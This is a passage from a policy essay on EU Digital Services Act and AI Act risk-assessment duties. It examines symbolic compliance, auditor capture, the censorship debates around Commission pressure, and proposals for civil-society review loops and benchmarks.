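Deference was also associated with defeat for the worker. In the main statistical model, each procedure that a judge deferred to reduced the worker's odds of winning at least part of the case to about a third (a coefficient of −1.10). For a worker who otherwise had a 50% chance, the chance fell to 25%. When a judge examined a procedure and found it adequate, the odds fell to about 30% of what they had been, so an unexamined policy helped the employer almost as much as one that had passed inspection. Judges also deferred to nearly twice as many procedures as they examined and approved.

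These figures do not prove that deference caused the defeats, because a judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The link between deference and defeat remained when they controlled for judges' politics and when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured workers more. It also held in 450 rulings on employers' requests to end a case without a trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the worker. But employers with formal policies may have had stronger cases in ways the students did not record.

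Krieger and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't depend on the direction of causation, because employers who read the judgments learn that a policy protects them either way. This reply is convincing about the employers' incentives, but less so as proof that the policies misled the judges.

The employment research also suggests that some internal procedures work. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier work finding that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, whereas agreements that held employers accountable for hiring goals and timetables increased their numbers in management. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's later book, includes the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective among its questions for future research. The finding on hiring goals suggests that targets are part of the answer, which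 is a problem for the DSA because it requires risk assessments but sets no targets for what they should achieve.

Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power and when the law required them to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives. Both conditions are common under the DSA. Most users have little power against a large platform, and the platform's effect on civic discourse is at least as hard to observe as a motive. But the Commission is better placed than a judge who has to rely on what a dismissed worker could find out, because it can demand internal data and investigate the same company for years.

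Griffin identifies several ways platforms could still shape the Commission's view. They can lobby and establish "best practices" that others come to expect. Regulators, auditors and researchers also depend on the platforms' own reports, databases and measurements. If every platform reports how many posts it removed, for example, people may start to judge safety by removals simply because that figure is available. Companies also publish their assessments before anyone outside can respond, so they choose which problems the later debate is about.

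It would be a sign of legal endogeneity if the Commission or a court accepted a mitigation measure because most platforms use it, without evidence that it reduces harm. Evidence against legal endogeneity would include a decision that rejected a common measure because the data showed it failing, or official standards that owed little to existing company practice. Griffin notes that the Commission has begun to issue fairly prescriptive guidance on some risks, such as child safety, which at least gives it a way to set the standard itself. But a few decisions rejecting ineffective measures would not settle the matter, because in the US sample deference reached the appeal courts only some 15 years after the Civil Rights Act.

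### Privacy paperwork and the managerial regulator

The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar process in privacy law, a field much closer to the DSA. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman asks why people's privacy seems so poorly protected when privacy laws have never looked stronger. Waldman drew on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance products, and on product demonstrations, webinars and industry literature.

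Waldman argues that both vague and clear privacy rules can fail. A vague duty, such as building "privacy by design" into a product, leaves compliance staff to decide what it means, and they tend to define it as avoiding lawsuits and investigations. Clear rules often concern procedure, so a company can buy software that produces the required records. Either way, the company ends up with training courses, checklists and audits that judges and officials may mistake for privacy protection. If a regulator orders a company to encrypt data to "industry standards", for instance, the industry decides how much protection customers get.

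This evidence differs from the employment research. Interviews and sales demonstrations can show how people understand a legal duty and what they buy to meet it, but not how much privacy was lost as a result. It can also be hard to tell a symbolic measure from a real but modest one unless someone has defined adequate privacy. This would be even harder for civic discourse. Waldman acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, but thinks they face strong pressures in the other direction.

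The theory is easiest to test where a procedure should change a decision. If companies collected less data after privacy reviews, or cancelled products that the reviews had criticised, the reviews would be more than symbols. Likewise, if hundreds of the assessments that the DSA requires before major launches never delayed or altered a launch, they would probably be a formality.

Waldman borrows the word "managerial" from the legal scholar Julie Cohen to describe a way of handling legal duties that puts efficiency before social welfare and paperwork before substance. In *Framing Regulatory Managerialism as an Object of Study and Strategic Displacement*, Cohen and Waldman (2023) turn from companies to the state. They argue that regulators have become entangled with managerial governance, that scholars understand this poorly, and that the consequences are increasingly dire.

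Regulatory managerialism would be harder to fix than legal endogeneity. Under legal endogeneity, officials adopt the companies' idea of compliance, which a more independent regulator could refuse to do. But if officials already think like managers, a stricter regulator may just demand better paperwork. Power had already noticed in 2004 that regulators who ranked companies by risk were starting to share a language with them, and even to resemble them in formal structure. Some regulators also stressed in public that failures would happen, partly to protect their own reputations.

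Traces of this appear in how authorities enforce the DSA. Griffin reports that Ireland's media regulator scores companies on formal risk factors to decide which to monitor most closely, and that Commission officials prefer dialogue and voluntary commitments, with formal enforcement as a last resort. Neither practice shows that procedure has displaced substance, since any authority with limited staff has to set priorities, and a private conversation can lead to a real change in a product. What these authorities count as success would be better evidence. The theory of regulatory managerialism fits an authority that closes a case when a company submits a revised assessment, but not one that returns a year later to measure whether fewer children see the harmful videos.

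### Who pays the auditor, and what an auditor can test

The DSA's independent audit is meant to prevent a company from judging its own compliance, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Article 37 limits the most obvious conflicts of interest. The audit firm may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result.

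An auditor may still want the company to hire it again the next year. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, before the DSA was adopted, that its audits were open to capture, meaning that auditors could come to serve the interests of the companies they examine. The risk is greater because there are so few customers. An accountancy firm with thousands of clients can risk offending one, but only the few designated services have to buy a DSA audit, and some of them belong to the same owner.

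An auditor's concern for its own reputation could have the opposite effect. If a firm approves a platform's safeguards and the Commission then fines the platform for them, other clients may trust the firm less. Secondary risk management might therefore make auditors stricter, or it might only make them more careful to say very little.

A completely independent auditor would still have to decide what to test. According to Power, auditors have traditionally preferred to give opinions on a company's management processes and have hesitated to say publicly whether its controls work, because effectiveness is hard to define and a wrong opinion can lead to a lawsuit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US passed after the Enron accounting scandal, required auditors to give an opinion on the effectiveness of controls over financial reporting. So a law can make auditors assess effectiveness as well as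 process. But financial auditors have detailed accounting standards that help them recognise an error, and nobody has written equivalent standards for public debate.

In the earlier election filter example, where the filter removed 900 false posts and 300 lawful ones, an auditor could confirm that the engineers tested the filter, that a manager approved it and that the figures are right. But the DSA sets no standard for deciding whether 300 wrongful removals are too many. The auditor could refuse to judge, apply a personal view, or use the company's own target.

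Using the company's target can reward low ambitions, although it looks like the most objective of these. Suppose one platform aims to review 90% of harassment reports within a day and manages 85%, while another aims for 60% and manages 65%. The first misses its target and the second beats its own, even though people who report harassment get faster help from the first.

The legal scholar Daphne Keller argues that audits push platforms to focus on what can be counted. An auditor can easily check how quickly moderators responded, but not whether they understood a joke in Slovak. Griffin sees some benefit in standard measurements because they let people compare companies and follow changes over time. They can also expose platforms that don't deliver the quick reviews they promise. But companies may move staff from unmeasured work to measured work.

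Audit firms may also spread the standards they apply. Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned in 2024 that traditional audit firms could impose their own standardised methods on this new market. Griffin expects both the "big four" accountancy firms and specialist consultancies to influence how platforms comply. Once a firm has accepted a safeguard from one platform, its next client can reasonably expect it to accept the same one. After a few years the safeguard may look like a legal requirement, even though no public authority chose it. Auditors would then be producing legal endogeneity, as lawyers did in employment law.

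Defenders of the system have good answers to some of these criticisms. Companies know how their algorithms work and which changes are possible, so a regulator that did everything itself would still depend on them for information. An auditor with access to internal systems can see things that outsiders cannot. Auditors have issued negative opinions, as a later section shows, and the DSA does not oblige the Commission to accept positive ones.

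These answers weaken the claim that companies simply buy approval. They are less effective against the claim that auditors check the wrong things, because an auditor can give a negative opinion over a missing document as well as over a failed safeguard. The reasons for the opinions therefore matter more than how many are negative. The critics' case would be weaker if auditors regularly used data to show that safeguards did not work, or if the Commission found serious failures where an auditor had found none and auditors became stricter as a result. The Commission's power to overrule is also limited. Griffin points out that wealthy companies can challenge its decisions in court, which may encourage it to stick to safe interpretations of the law.

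### What the AI Act leaves to providers

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung similarly argue that many of the law's central provisions leave critical regulatory tasks to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective ways for people to seek redress.

Most of Smuha and Yeung's detailed argument concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rather than models with systemic risk. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, but a provider can avoid most of the duties by concluding that its own system poses no significant risk. The authorities can challenge that conclusion. Other providers must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until what remains is "acceptable". Smuha and Yeung object that the provider decides what is acceptable, when the people who would suffer the harm might disagree.

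Smuha and Yeung are also concerned about who will explain what such open terms mean. Under the EU's data protection law, public regulators publish guidance and usually let people comment on a draft first. For high-risk AI, they expect providers to rely mainly on technical standards from European standards bodies. These rules do not apply yet, so nobody can check the prediction against practice.

Critics also object that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can carry out their own evaluations and audits and need no public licence. Because the AI Act requires neither an outside audit nor a published assessment, outsiders are less likely than under the DSA to notice when a provider's procedure has become a formality.

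Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office one way to check a model without relying on the provider's paperwork, by allowing the Commission to evaluate the model itself. If a provider reports that its model refuses to help with a cyberattack, officials can give the model the same requests and compare the answers. They could also discover that the provider's tests were too easy. This works best for capabilities that officials can test directly. A provider's claim that its model poses no significant risk to "society as a whole" is much harder to check this way.

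## The argument that vague risk duties invite state control of lawful speech

Some critics think the main danger of Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA is that officials will use them to make companies restrict lawful speech. These critics fear a stronger Commission, even though that is an obvious remedy if companies assess themselves too gently. Griffin notes that the Commission's large enforcement team and fairly detailed guidance might please people who worry about corporate power, but have often alarmed civil society groups.

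### How pressure can reach a lawful post

Suppose that a week before an election, a climate group posts a video accusing the government of hiding pollution figures. The video exaggerates, but it is legal. Critics fear a sequence like this:

1. The DSA requires the platform to reduce risks to civic discourse and does not define the term. Recital 84 adds that companies should also look at information that is legal but contributes to a systemic risk, including disinformation.
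2. The Commission can impose a large fine if it finds the company's measures inadequate.
3. In a private meeting, an official asks what the company is doing about election disinformation. The official does not mention the video, or any other post.
4. The company cannot tell how much would be enough. To be safe, it broadens its rules on misleading content and makes its filters stricter.
5. The video disappears, and the group gets a notice that it broke the company's rules.

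The group can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body, but the argument will probably be about whether the video broke the rules. The group may never learn that a meeting influenced those rules, and the Commission has made no public decision that the group could challenge in court.

Griffin argues that risk duties move power from courts and legislatures to regulators. Governments can also abuse ordinary laws, and Griffin cites recent crackdowns on pro-Palestinian and climate movements across Europe. But people could read those restrictions, criticise them and challenge them in court.

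On this argument, vague risk duties can lead to censorship even if nobody wants it. Seamus Allen, a critic of the DSA, warns in *The Digital Services Act* that the law may encourage companies to remove truthful and harmless posts, a result its creators did not intend.

Barata and Calvet-Bademunt (2023), in *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning*, also object that the Commission, which enforces the systemic-risk duties, is a political body, whereas the national regulators that enforce other parts of the DSA are independent. They examine a study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published in 2023. The study treated "anything published" by a Kremlin-aligned party as a potential systemic risk, and an account with no link to the Russian state could count as aligned if it produced posts that repeated Kremlin narratives. Its examples of problematic content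 included claims that Europe would run out of gas in the winter, which a worried householder might sincerely believe. The study did not order platforms to do anything, but Barata and Calvet-Bademunt worry about it as a precedent, because it was the first on systemic risks and seemed to favour more active moderation.

### Letters from a commissioner

The best-documented pressure came publicly from Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the DSA until he resigned in September 2024. During riots in France in July 2023, he suggested that the authorities could block platforms that failed to act. Access Now, a digital rights group, and 65 other organisations asked him to clarify. Breton replied that Europe opposes arbitrary blocking. In *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable* (2023), which includes his reply, Access Now welcomed the assurance and said it dealt with most of the concerns.

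In October 2023, after war broke out in Gaza and Israel, Breton wrote to Meta, X, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation, and asked for answers within 24 hours. Twenty-eight organisations objected in ARTICLE 19's *Civil society open letter to Commissioner Breton* (2023). They said that he had treated disinformation as if it were illegal, that the DSA sets no 24-hour deadline, and that it does not oblige companies to enforce all their own policies consistently. Company rules often ban speech that human rights law would not allow a state to ban, so an official who demands strict enforcement of those rules can get lawful posts removed without changing any law.

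The organisations were particularly concerned about human rights defenders and historically oppressed groups. A video of an atrocity may break a platform's rules on violence but also serve as evidence in a later trial. Breton (2024) answered that armed conflict required extreme vigilance and that he had been open with the platforms from the beginning.

Griffin cites a report by 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, that Meta made its filters stricter that same month. These filters estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. For posts mentioning Palestine, Meta reportedly lowered the likelihood required for removal from 80% to 25%. If the estimates were accurate, a post just above the new threshold had about a 75% chance of breaking no rule. This account illustrates how a company can restrict far more speech without publishing a new rule, though it doesn't prove that Breton's letter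 caused the change.

Breton wrote again in August 2024, this time to X's owner, Elon Musk, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on the platform. He warned of "spillovers" into the EU. Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation replied in ARTICLE 19's *Commissioner Breton needs to stop politicising the Digital Services Act* (2024) that a newsworthy interview is not in itself a systemic risk. They also asked what a platform could do about speech before it happened, short of monitoring everyone.

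These groups support the DSA and want the Commission to enforce it firmly. They could object to Breton's letters because he published them, but it is harder to object to a remark made in a meeting.

### Where companies and governments want the same thing

Griffin thinks companies often won't resist state control of speech, even though they earn money from what people post. A government that wants to control political speech and a company that wants to comply cheaply will both prefer to describe risks as harmful posts and dangerous users. Small adjustments to existing moderation systems can satisfy both, because the company keeps its recommendation algorithm and advertising business while the government gets closer monitoring of what people say. State intervention can therefore increase without reducing corporate influence.

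Griffin's example is a tool that Meta, Snap and TikTok launched in 2024 to coordinate how they handle content that encourages self-harm. The law generally would not require them to remove such content. Companies first built shared databases of this kind for child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Many people will think there is good reason to extend them to content that encourages self-harm, but the companies could add other lawful material in the same way.

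Under the DSA, law enforcement agencies can also become "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first, and the Commission has suggested that good risk mitigation includes promptly removing what the police report. Griffin cites evidence from British and Israeli police indicating that platforms comply with 80% to 90% of removal requests, many of which allege only a breach of company rules. Those figures come from outside the EU, and a high rate could mean that the police mostly report clear violations. They still raise concerns for protest movements, because the police might ask a platform to remove a post calling for a demonstration, even if no court would ban the post.

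Some evidence weighs against this argument. In April 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into Facebook and Instagram, and Griffin notes that one possible breach was that Instagram recommended too little political content. This suggests that the Commission does not only want platforms to carry less contentious speech. Griffin also accepts that leaving everything online does not leave everyone free to speak, because harassment drives some people off a platform.

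Palumbo adds that the Commission can also influence AI model providers, although scholars have so far discussed this mixing of public and private decisions only for platforms.

### Husovec's red line

Martin Husovec's article on the DSA's "red line" (2024) is the main legal answer to the fear that the Commission will become a "Ministry of Truth". Husovec agrees that Article 34 is extremely broad, but argues that the duty to assess risks is broader than the duty to reduce them. Even if a company has to study lawful disinformation under Article 34, the Commission cannot necessarily use Article 35 to make the company suppress it.

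The argument is about who may make rules about speech. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows restrictions on rights only if a law provides for them. Under the DSA, parliaments decide what is illegal, and regulators enforce those decisions. If the Commission banned a lawful opinion, it would be acting as a legislature and taking a power that the member states never gave it. Husovec stresses that even a proportionate restriction is invalid if the institution imposing it has no authority to do so.

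Husovec therefore argues that where a risk comes only from illegal content, the Commission may demand measures aimed at that content, including removals and numerical targets. Where lawful speech contributes to the risk, its demands must be "content-neutral", meaning they cannot depend on what a post says. For the climate video, the Commission could ask the platform to slow the spread of any post that suddenly goes viral, limit fake accounts or give users better controls, but not to demote videos that accuse the government of hiding pollution figures. In a crisis, the Commission could act faster, but under the same limit. If neutral measures fail, Husovec wants parliaments to use the evidence that the DSA has produced to decide whether a new content rule is justified.

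Palumbo doubts that the distinction will hold in practice, because it may be difficult to design measures against disinformation that do not discriminate against certain content. A measure that slows viral posts is formally neutral, but it will affect breaking news and calls to protest more than recipes. Husovec counts labels and fact-checking as neutral measures, but someone has to choose which claims to check, and he concedes that even fact-checking restricts someone's expression to some degree.

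No European court had settled the question when Palumbo's article appeared in January 2026, and a judgment might still leave a gap, because the red line binds the Commission while companies remain free to ban lawful posts under their own terms. If a company "voluntarily" tightens its rules after an official's hint, the Commission can say it required nothing. Husovec's argument gives a company willing to go to court a strong defence, but it is much less useful to the climate group when the company would rather avoid a dispute. Husovec recognises part of this problem. He doubts that official codes of conduct should contain targets for suppressing lawful content, such as cutting off advertising money for all "pro-Kremlin disinformation", if Article 35 could not be used to enforce them.

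### The American censorship charge

Republicans in the US Congress go further and say that censorship is already happening. The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, subpoenaed nine technology companies and later a tenth, OpenAI. Its staff published internal documents in two reports, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). The reports call the DSA a "comprehensive digital censorship law" and say that it also restricts Americans, because most large platforms apply one set of content rules worldwide.

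The 2025 report relies heavily on a closed workshop that the Commission held for platforms and civil society groups in May 2025. In one exercise, the Commission classed the comment "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The committee calls this an ordinary political slogan. The phrase can be used that way, but it can also be a comment under an abusive picture of a migrant, so judging the classification requires knowing the rest of the exercise. Companies at the workshop were also asked how they could deal with memes that spread hatred, and how they should update their terms and conditions in light of the risks they had found.

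The report also cites examples from national authorities. A Polish research institute flagged a TikTok post for saying that electric cars are neither ecological nor economical, and French police told X to remove a satirical post about immigration policy. These requests are troubling but are weak evidence about Articles 34 and 35, because they came from national bodies and the French one dates from June 2023, before the risk duties applied to X.

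The second report has stronger evidence, because some of it records what companies privately thought:

- Google staff wrote in June 2023 that they did not really have a choice about joining the supposedly voluntary forums on disinformation. The committee counts more than 100 meetings in these and similar forums.
- A TikTok document from March 2024 described changes to its worldwide guidelines as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "coded statements" that normalise unequal treatment and "misinformation that undermines public trust".
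- Meta's notes of a meeting in March 2024 record the head of the Commission's DSA enforcement unit discussing guidelines for elections. Platforms that departed from them would need alternatives that were "equal or better".

The TikTok document is the best evidence for the mechanism critics describe. TikTok restricted speech that is probably legal in many places and gave the DSA as its reason. But in the sentence about compliance, it does not say which article required the changes or whether any official had asked for them. The Google emails are about codes that existed before the risk duties took effect. They suggest that the Commission could already exert informal pressure, and that the DSA has since added the threat of a large fine.

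The committee's most serious accusation is that the Commission worked against conservative and populist parties in elections. (A later section covers the Romanian case.) Before Slovakia's 2023 election, TikTok's moderators treated statements such as "there are only two genders" as hate speech, although the company noted that some of these views were common in Slovak politics. TikTok's moderation guidance proves this, but it does not prove that the Commission asked for it. Particle News' *House Judiciary Report Says EU's DSA Reaches Beyond Europe*, a news summary, describes a Commission email that flagged 63 accounts to TikTok in Slovakia. TikTok banned 19 of them after its own checks under its hate-speech rules. It evidently did not just follow orders, but a list of accounts from an EU official is still pressure that the public would not normally see.

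The Commission rejects the charge and denies interfering in national elections. The 2025 report itself records the EU's position that the DSA applies only in Europe and targets only illegal or harmful content. This leaves much of the dispute open, because harmful content can be legal. According to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, EU regulators also insist in a report on systemic risks that the rules protect free expression and that excessive moderation by companies is itself a risk to civic discourse. This is a fair reading of Article 34, which lists freedom of expression among the rights at stake. It would reassure critics more if companies expected to be penalized for removing too much content as well as too little.

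The French fact-checkers TF1 Info found that the committee had confused the election guidelines' recommendations with legal obligations, according to a summary by Particle News. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them has to convince the officials who can fine it that its alternative works equally well, and most companies will find it easier to comply.

Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee published a rebuttal, *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which compares the DSA's rules on illegal content with US laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright. The comparison is reasonable for illegal content, but it doesn't answer the objection to Articles 34 and 35, which also cover lawful speech.

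The dispute is likely to continue in some form. Jahangir and Jackson (2026) report in *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?* that Jordan will lead a smaller group of House Republicans after the November 2026 elections, and ask whether he will continue his campaign from that position.

### Agreement on vagueness, disagreement on the remedy

Critics who agree on little else object to the vagueness of "systemic risk" in the DSA. The European Conservative's *NGOs Urge EU To Protect Free Speech Under the Digital Services Act* describes a letter in which more than 50 organisations complained that "systemic risk" and "disinformation" are too broad. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, likewise warns in *Why Freedom of Expression Must Be the Centerpiece of Systemic Risk Assessments* that the ambiguity of "systemic risk" could lead to overbroad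 interpretations.

The critics' remedies are hard to combine. Husovec would narrow what the Commission can demand and leave content rules to parliaments. Barata and Calvet-Bademunt prefer to counter disinformation with media literacy, public service media and more varied sources of news. The House committee wants US legislation to protect American speech from foreign rules. ARTICLE 19, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want to keep the duties but add official guidelines on what counts as a systemic risk and what evidence companies need.

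More guidelines would make the duties less vague, but the Commission would write them. It issued guidelines on elections in 2024, and the House committee now cites them as proof of censorship. Rules passed by a parliament would be easier for the climate group to read and to challenge in court. But they would not satisfy the committee, which also objects to German authorities' classification of a post about deporting criminal migrants as incitement to hatred.

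## The defence of open-ended risk duties

Some scholars think that neither the Commission nor a parliament should define good public debate. They see the vagueness of Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA as an advantage, because it lets many people argue about the definition and correct it from year to year. According to *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (2026), a research agenda from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the openness is deliberate, and companies, researchers and other groups are supposed to work out together, over repeated rounds, what counts as a systemic risk.

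### Why make the company look

The general case for meta-regulation starts with the fact that a platform's staff know which features are coming and what happened in testing. It therefore makes sense for the company to search for the risks, with its own data and at its own expense.

Detailed rules also go out of date. Suppose a parliament banned autoplay for children under 13. A platform could switch autoplay off and start the next clip whenever a child touches the screen, which might keep children watching just as long. The ban would not cover this design, but Article 34 of the DSA would still apply because it requires platforms to assess effects on children whatever the feature is called. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was partly out of date before it became law. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add rules for the models behind products like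 ChatGPT after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Open-ended duties also let legislators act while they still disagree. Griffin calls this "constructive ambiguity", and a defender can count it as a strength. Sullivan and Pielemeier think the ambiguity is a challenge but leaves room for flexibility and experiment.

These are good reasons to make a company look for harm, but weaker reasons to let it decide how much harm is acceptable. The engineers behind the election filter can count the lawful posts it removes, but that does not qualify them to judge how many such removals are acceptable.

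### Eder's search for someone to set the standard

To solve this problem, the legal scholar Niklas Eder proposes in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that the state police the overall effects of platforms, much as it checks that food and toys are safe, so that individuals don't have to. Users can already appeal under the DSA when a platform removes their posts or shows them to fewer people. But they can't appeal against a recommendation algorithm as a whole, and an appeal doesn't help someone who never used the platform but lives with the result of an election it influenced. Human reviewers also can't keep up with automated decisions.

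Eder illustrates the difficulty by comparing content moderation to running a factory that emits carbon dioxide. Both affect everyone, so neither is a purely private matter. The state can measure the factory's emissions and set a limit. If it limits some kind of speech, however, it influences the debate that decides who governs next, and a government could use that power to stay in office. Freedom of expression also binds public bodies directly. Eder concludes that the Commission and the board of national regulators should not define the concrete standards themselves.

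Eder finds problems with the other candidates too:

- Platforms want to maximise profit, so their own standards lack credibility. Their terms and conditions cannot justify the harm either, because many of the people affected never agreed to them.
- Auditors probably have little expertise in content moderation and have no particular claim to speak for the public. Even platforms and large consulting firms told the Commission that auditors should not define the standards.
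- Human rights experts can clarify a choice, but they will disagree about the answer, and many of them charge companies for their advice.
- Courts could develop standards over time, but it is hard to predict how they would apply fundamental rights to something like a recommendation algorithm.

That leaves civil society, a loose term for campaign groups, affected communities and independent experts. Many of these groups would criticise what the companies had done, and the companies would have to answer. Each round would make the standards for good public debate more precise, without any single group defining them. Eder calls this a "virtuous loop".

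### One turn of the loop

An invented example, set on the real timetable of the first DSA assessments, shows how the loop should work:

1. In August 2023, a video platform assesses the risk that its algorithm recommends extreme dieting videos to teenagers. It counts only videos that break its rules, finds few of them and changes little.
2. Over the next year, an auditor examines the assessment, and the Commission and the national regulators read it.
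3. In November 2024, the platform publishes the assessment. An eating disorder charity notices that the count leaves out lawful dieting videos.
4. In early 2025, researchers obtain data from the platform and find that some teenagers see dozens of these videos a day. They and the charity propose a count that includes them.
5. The Commission asks the platform how it will respond, without saying how many videos are too many.
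6. In August 2025, the platform uses the new count in its latest assessment, or explains why it has not.
7. People recovering from eating disorders then complain that the platform has started to hide their posts as well, and the next round has to deal with that.

The last step shows the appeal of a loop over a fixed standard. If the charity had written a permanent rule in 2025, that rule might have overlooked the people in recovery.

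None of this can happen unless the platform publishes its assessment in time for criticism to matter. In the first round, platforms had to finish their second assessment three months before the public could read the first, so outside criticism could influence only the third, two years after the process began. On the same timetable, the public would read the third near the end of 2026, unless the company published it early. People can also ask the Commission for a report under freedom of information rules. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin note that in November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission should not presume that every such report must stay secret, though the finding is not binding.

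Critics also need data. Without it, they can only check whether a report is consistent with itself. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre that studied the reports of 19 services, called the first round of reports an important step towards accountability but said a lack of data undermined outside analysis. The detailed rules that let researchers request a platform's internal data came into force only in October 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, based on work with other researchers, concludes that the definition of systemic risk is a less pressing problem than the shortage of frequent and open information about what platforms have already assessed.

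The charity and the researchers also need money for their work. Eder suggests funding it from the supervisory fee that the largest platforms pay the Commission, which is capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. A company with a net income of €20 billion would pay at most €10 million. Even a small share of that would cover several studies, though the critics would then depend on money that the Commission distributes.

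Finally, the regulator has to react, and it can do so quickly when a rule is clear. Four organisations complained in February 2024 that LinkedIn was breaking the DSA's restrictions on targeted advertising, and the Commission asked the company for information less than three weeks later. Officials have much less basis for acting on a complaint that a platform has misunderstood civic discourse.

### Making consultation compulsory

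Outside groups advised platforms long before the DSA, and Eder accepts four common objections to that practice. Companies decide when to consult and on what. They can ignore the advice. The groups often disagree, which leaves the choice with the company. Groups with more money and better organisation have more influence.

Eder answers the first two objections by proposing guidelines, in which the Commission and the board of national regulators would set out what serious consultation involves. A platform that ignored them would risk a finding that it had assessed its risks badly, so platforms would no longer consult only out of courtesy. Civil society would supply the views on risk, and the Commission would make sure that companies listened to them.

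For the other two, Eder proposes "social media councils", independent panels that would hear the different groups, commission research on neglected views and publish reasoned recommendations. Meta's Oversight Board is the main example, though Eder does not insist on copying it. In the election filter case, a council might say that it considers one wrongly removed political post as bad as three false posts that stay up, and explain why. This would make public a weighting that a company can otherwise hide in a severity rating. The platform could reject the council's view, but it would have to justify its decision to the Commission, and anyone could challenge the council's reasoning before the next round.

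Only part of this is a defence of the law as it stands. The DSA already has the yearly cycle and the published reports, but it mentions consulting civil society during risk assessment only in its preamble, and it requires no councils. Eder stresses that the Commission could empower civil society but might not. If it doesn't, Eder predicts, the DSA will leave outside groups weaker than before. When consultation was voluntary, a platform's policy staff could talk to a charity and reject its advice at no legal risk. Now that rejected advice could count against the company in an investigation, its lawyers will probably tell it to consult as little as possible.

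Eder does not settle who would choose the members of a council, and whoever chooses them will influence the weights it recommends. The proposal could also expose platforms to state pressure. If a council advises a platform to hide certain lawful posts, and the platform must explain its refusal to officials who can fine it, the advice has some of the force of a government demand, although no official wrote it. Eder's plan would still need something like Husovec's limit on what the Commission may require.

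### Benchmarks and an open concept

Sally Broughton Micova, a communications scholar who works with the Brussels think tank CERRE, wants risk assessment to be more exact. In *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment Under the DSA*, Broughton Micova and Calef (2023) argued that somebody must establish what "good" looks like and set benchmarks for each area of risk. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Booking.com, Tencent and the French and British media regulators supported or contributed to the project. CERRE says that they are not responsible for the contents. The proposal does not obviously favour the companies, since outsiders would measure platforms against common benchmarks.

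For terrorist content, for example, Broughton Micova (2024), in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, wants benchmarks that balance targets for preventing people from seeing such content with targets for protecting fundamental rights. A platform can easily reach the first target by deleting anything doubtful, including a journalist's report on an attack, but checking it against the second would reveal those excessive removals.

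Broughton Micova also wants people to compare services instead of judging each one alone. Many platforms, for example, use shared databases of digital fingerprints to recognise banned videos. If someone adds a lawful video by mistake, every platform that relies on the database may delete it, and each company's own assessment could miss the larger effect. The proposal partly answers Griffin's complaint that nobody examines what happens when all the major platforms adopt the same restriction. *Cross-cutting issues for DSA systemic risk management*, which Broughton Micova wrote with several co-authors, adds that researchers should pool evidence on mitigation measures, and possibly run experiments, to find out which work.

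Most of the defence consists of proposals for reform. Broughton Micova judged that the first published risk assessments revealed little, partly because each company had divided up the risks in its own way. The audits were more encouraging. LinkedIn's auditors objected to the information it gave users about removed content and to limits on users' ability to complain, and the company promised to fix both by early 2025. Meta's auditors found that its transparency reports lacked measures of accuracy, and Meta had added them by the time the audit was published. Both cases involved fairly specific duties elsewhere in the DSA, but Broughton Micova infers that audits could also improve risk management if regulators or outside groups set clearer expectations.

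However, benchmarks do not remove the disagreement over values. Eder warns against letting technical standards obscure hard moral questions. Terrorist content at least has a legal definition, but someone would have to decide what to count before setting a numerical target for civic discourse. In *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks ensures flexibility and transparency*, Marsh and Loi propose interpreting "systemic risk" broadly when researchers apply for data or funding, so that a platform could not refuse data on an unfamiliar harm. But they also want enough standardisation for regulators to treat companies alike and compare trends across services.

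In *It will be what we want it to be*, Mateus Correia de Carvalho (2025) puts more weight on how open the concept of systemic risk is. The paper treats the DSA and the AI Act as one framework for the AI systems that large platforms use, such as recommendation algorithms, and finds three commitments in it. Companies should look at how a system interacts with the people and institutions around it, as well as at the technology. Their methods should suit the context. Civil society should help to identify and reduce the risks. On this reading, a platform that tested its algorithm only for technical errors would have missed much of what the law requires.

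This argument defends the two laws' aims without claiming that they succeed. Correia de Carvalho says it remains especially unclear how civil society can take part, and lists formal and informal ways to do so as a starting point for criticism and further study. The list later became the basis for Correia de Carvalho and Griffin's Paris workshop.

### Who takes part

Griffin's main objection to the loop is that "civil society" has no single set of interests. Some groups want platforms to remove more abuse, while others want them to remove less speech, and those with money and contacts are most likely to be heard. The workshop and interviews by Correia de Carvalho and Griffin provide the most detailed evidence on whether this has happened. They focused on online hate speech and harassment and recorded participants' experiences, without access to the companies' or the Commission's internal discussions.

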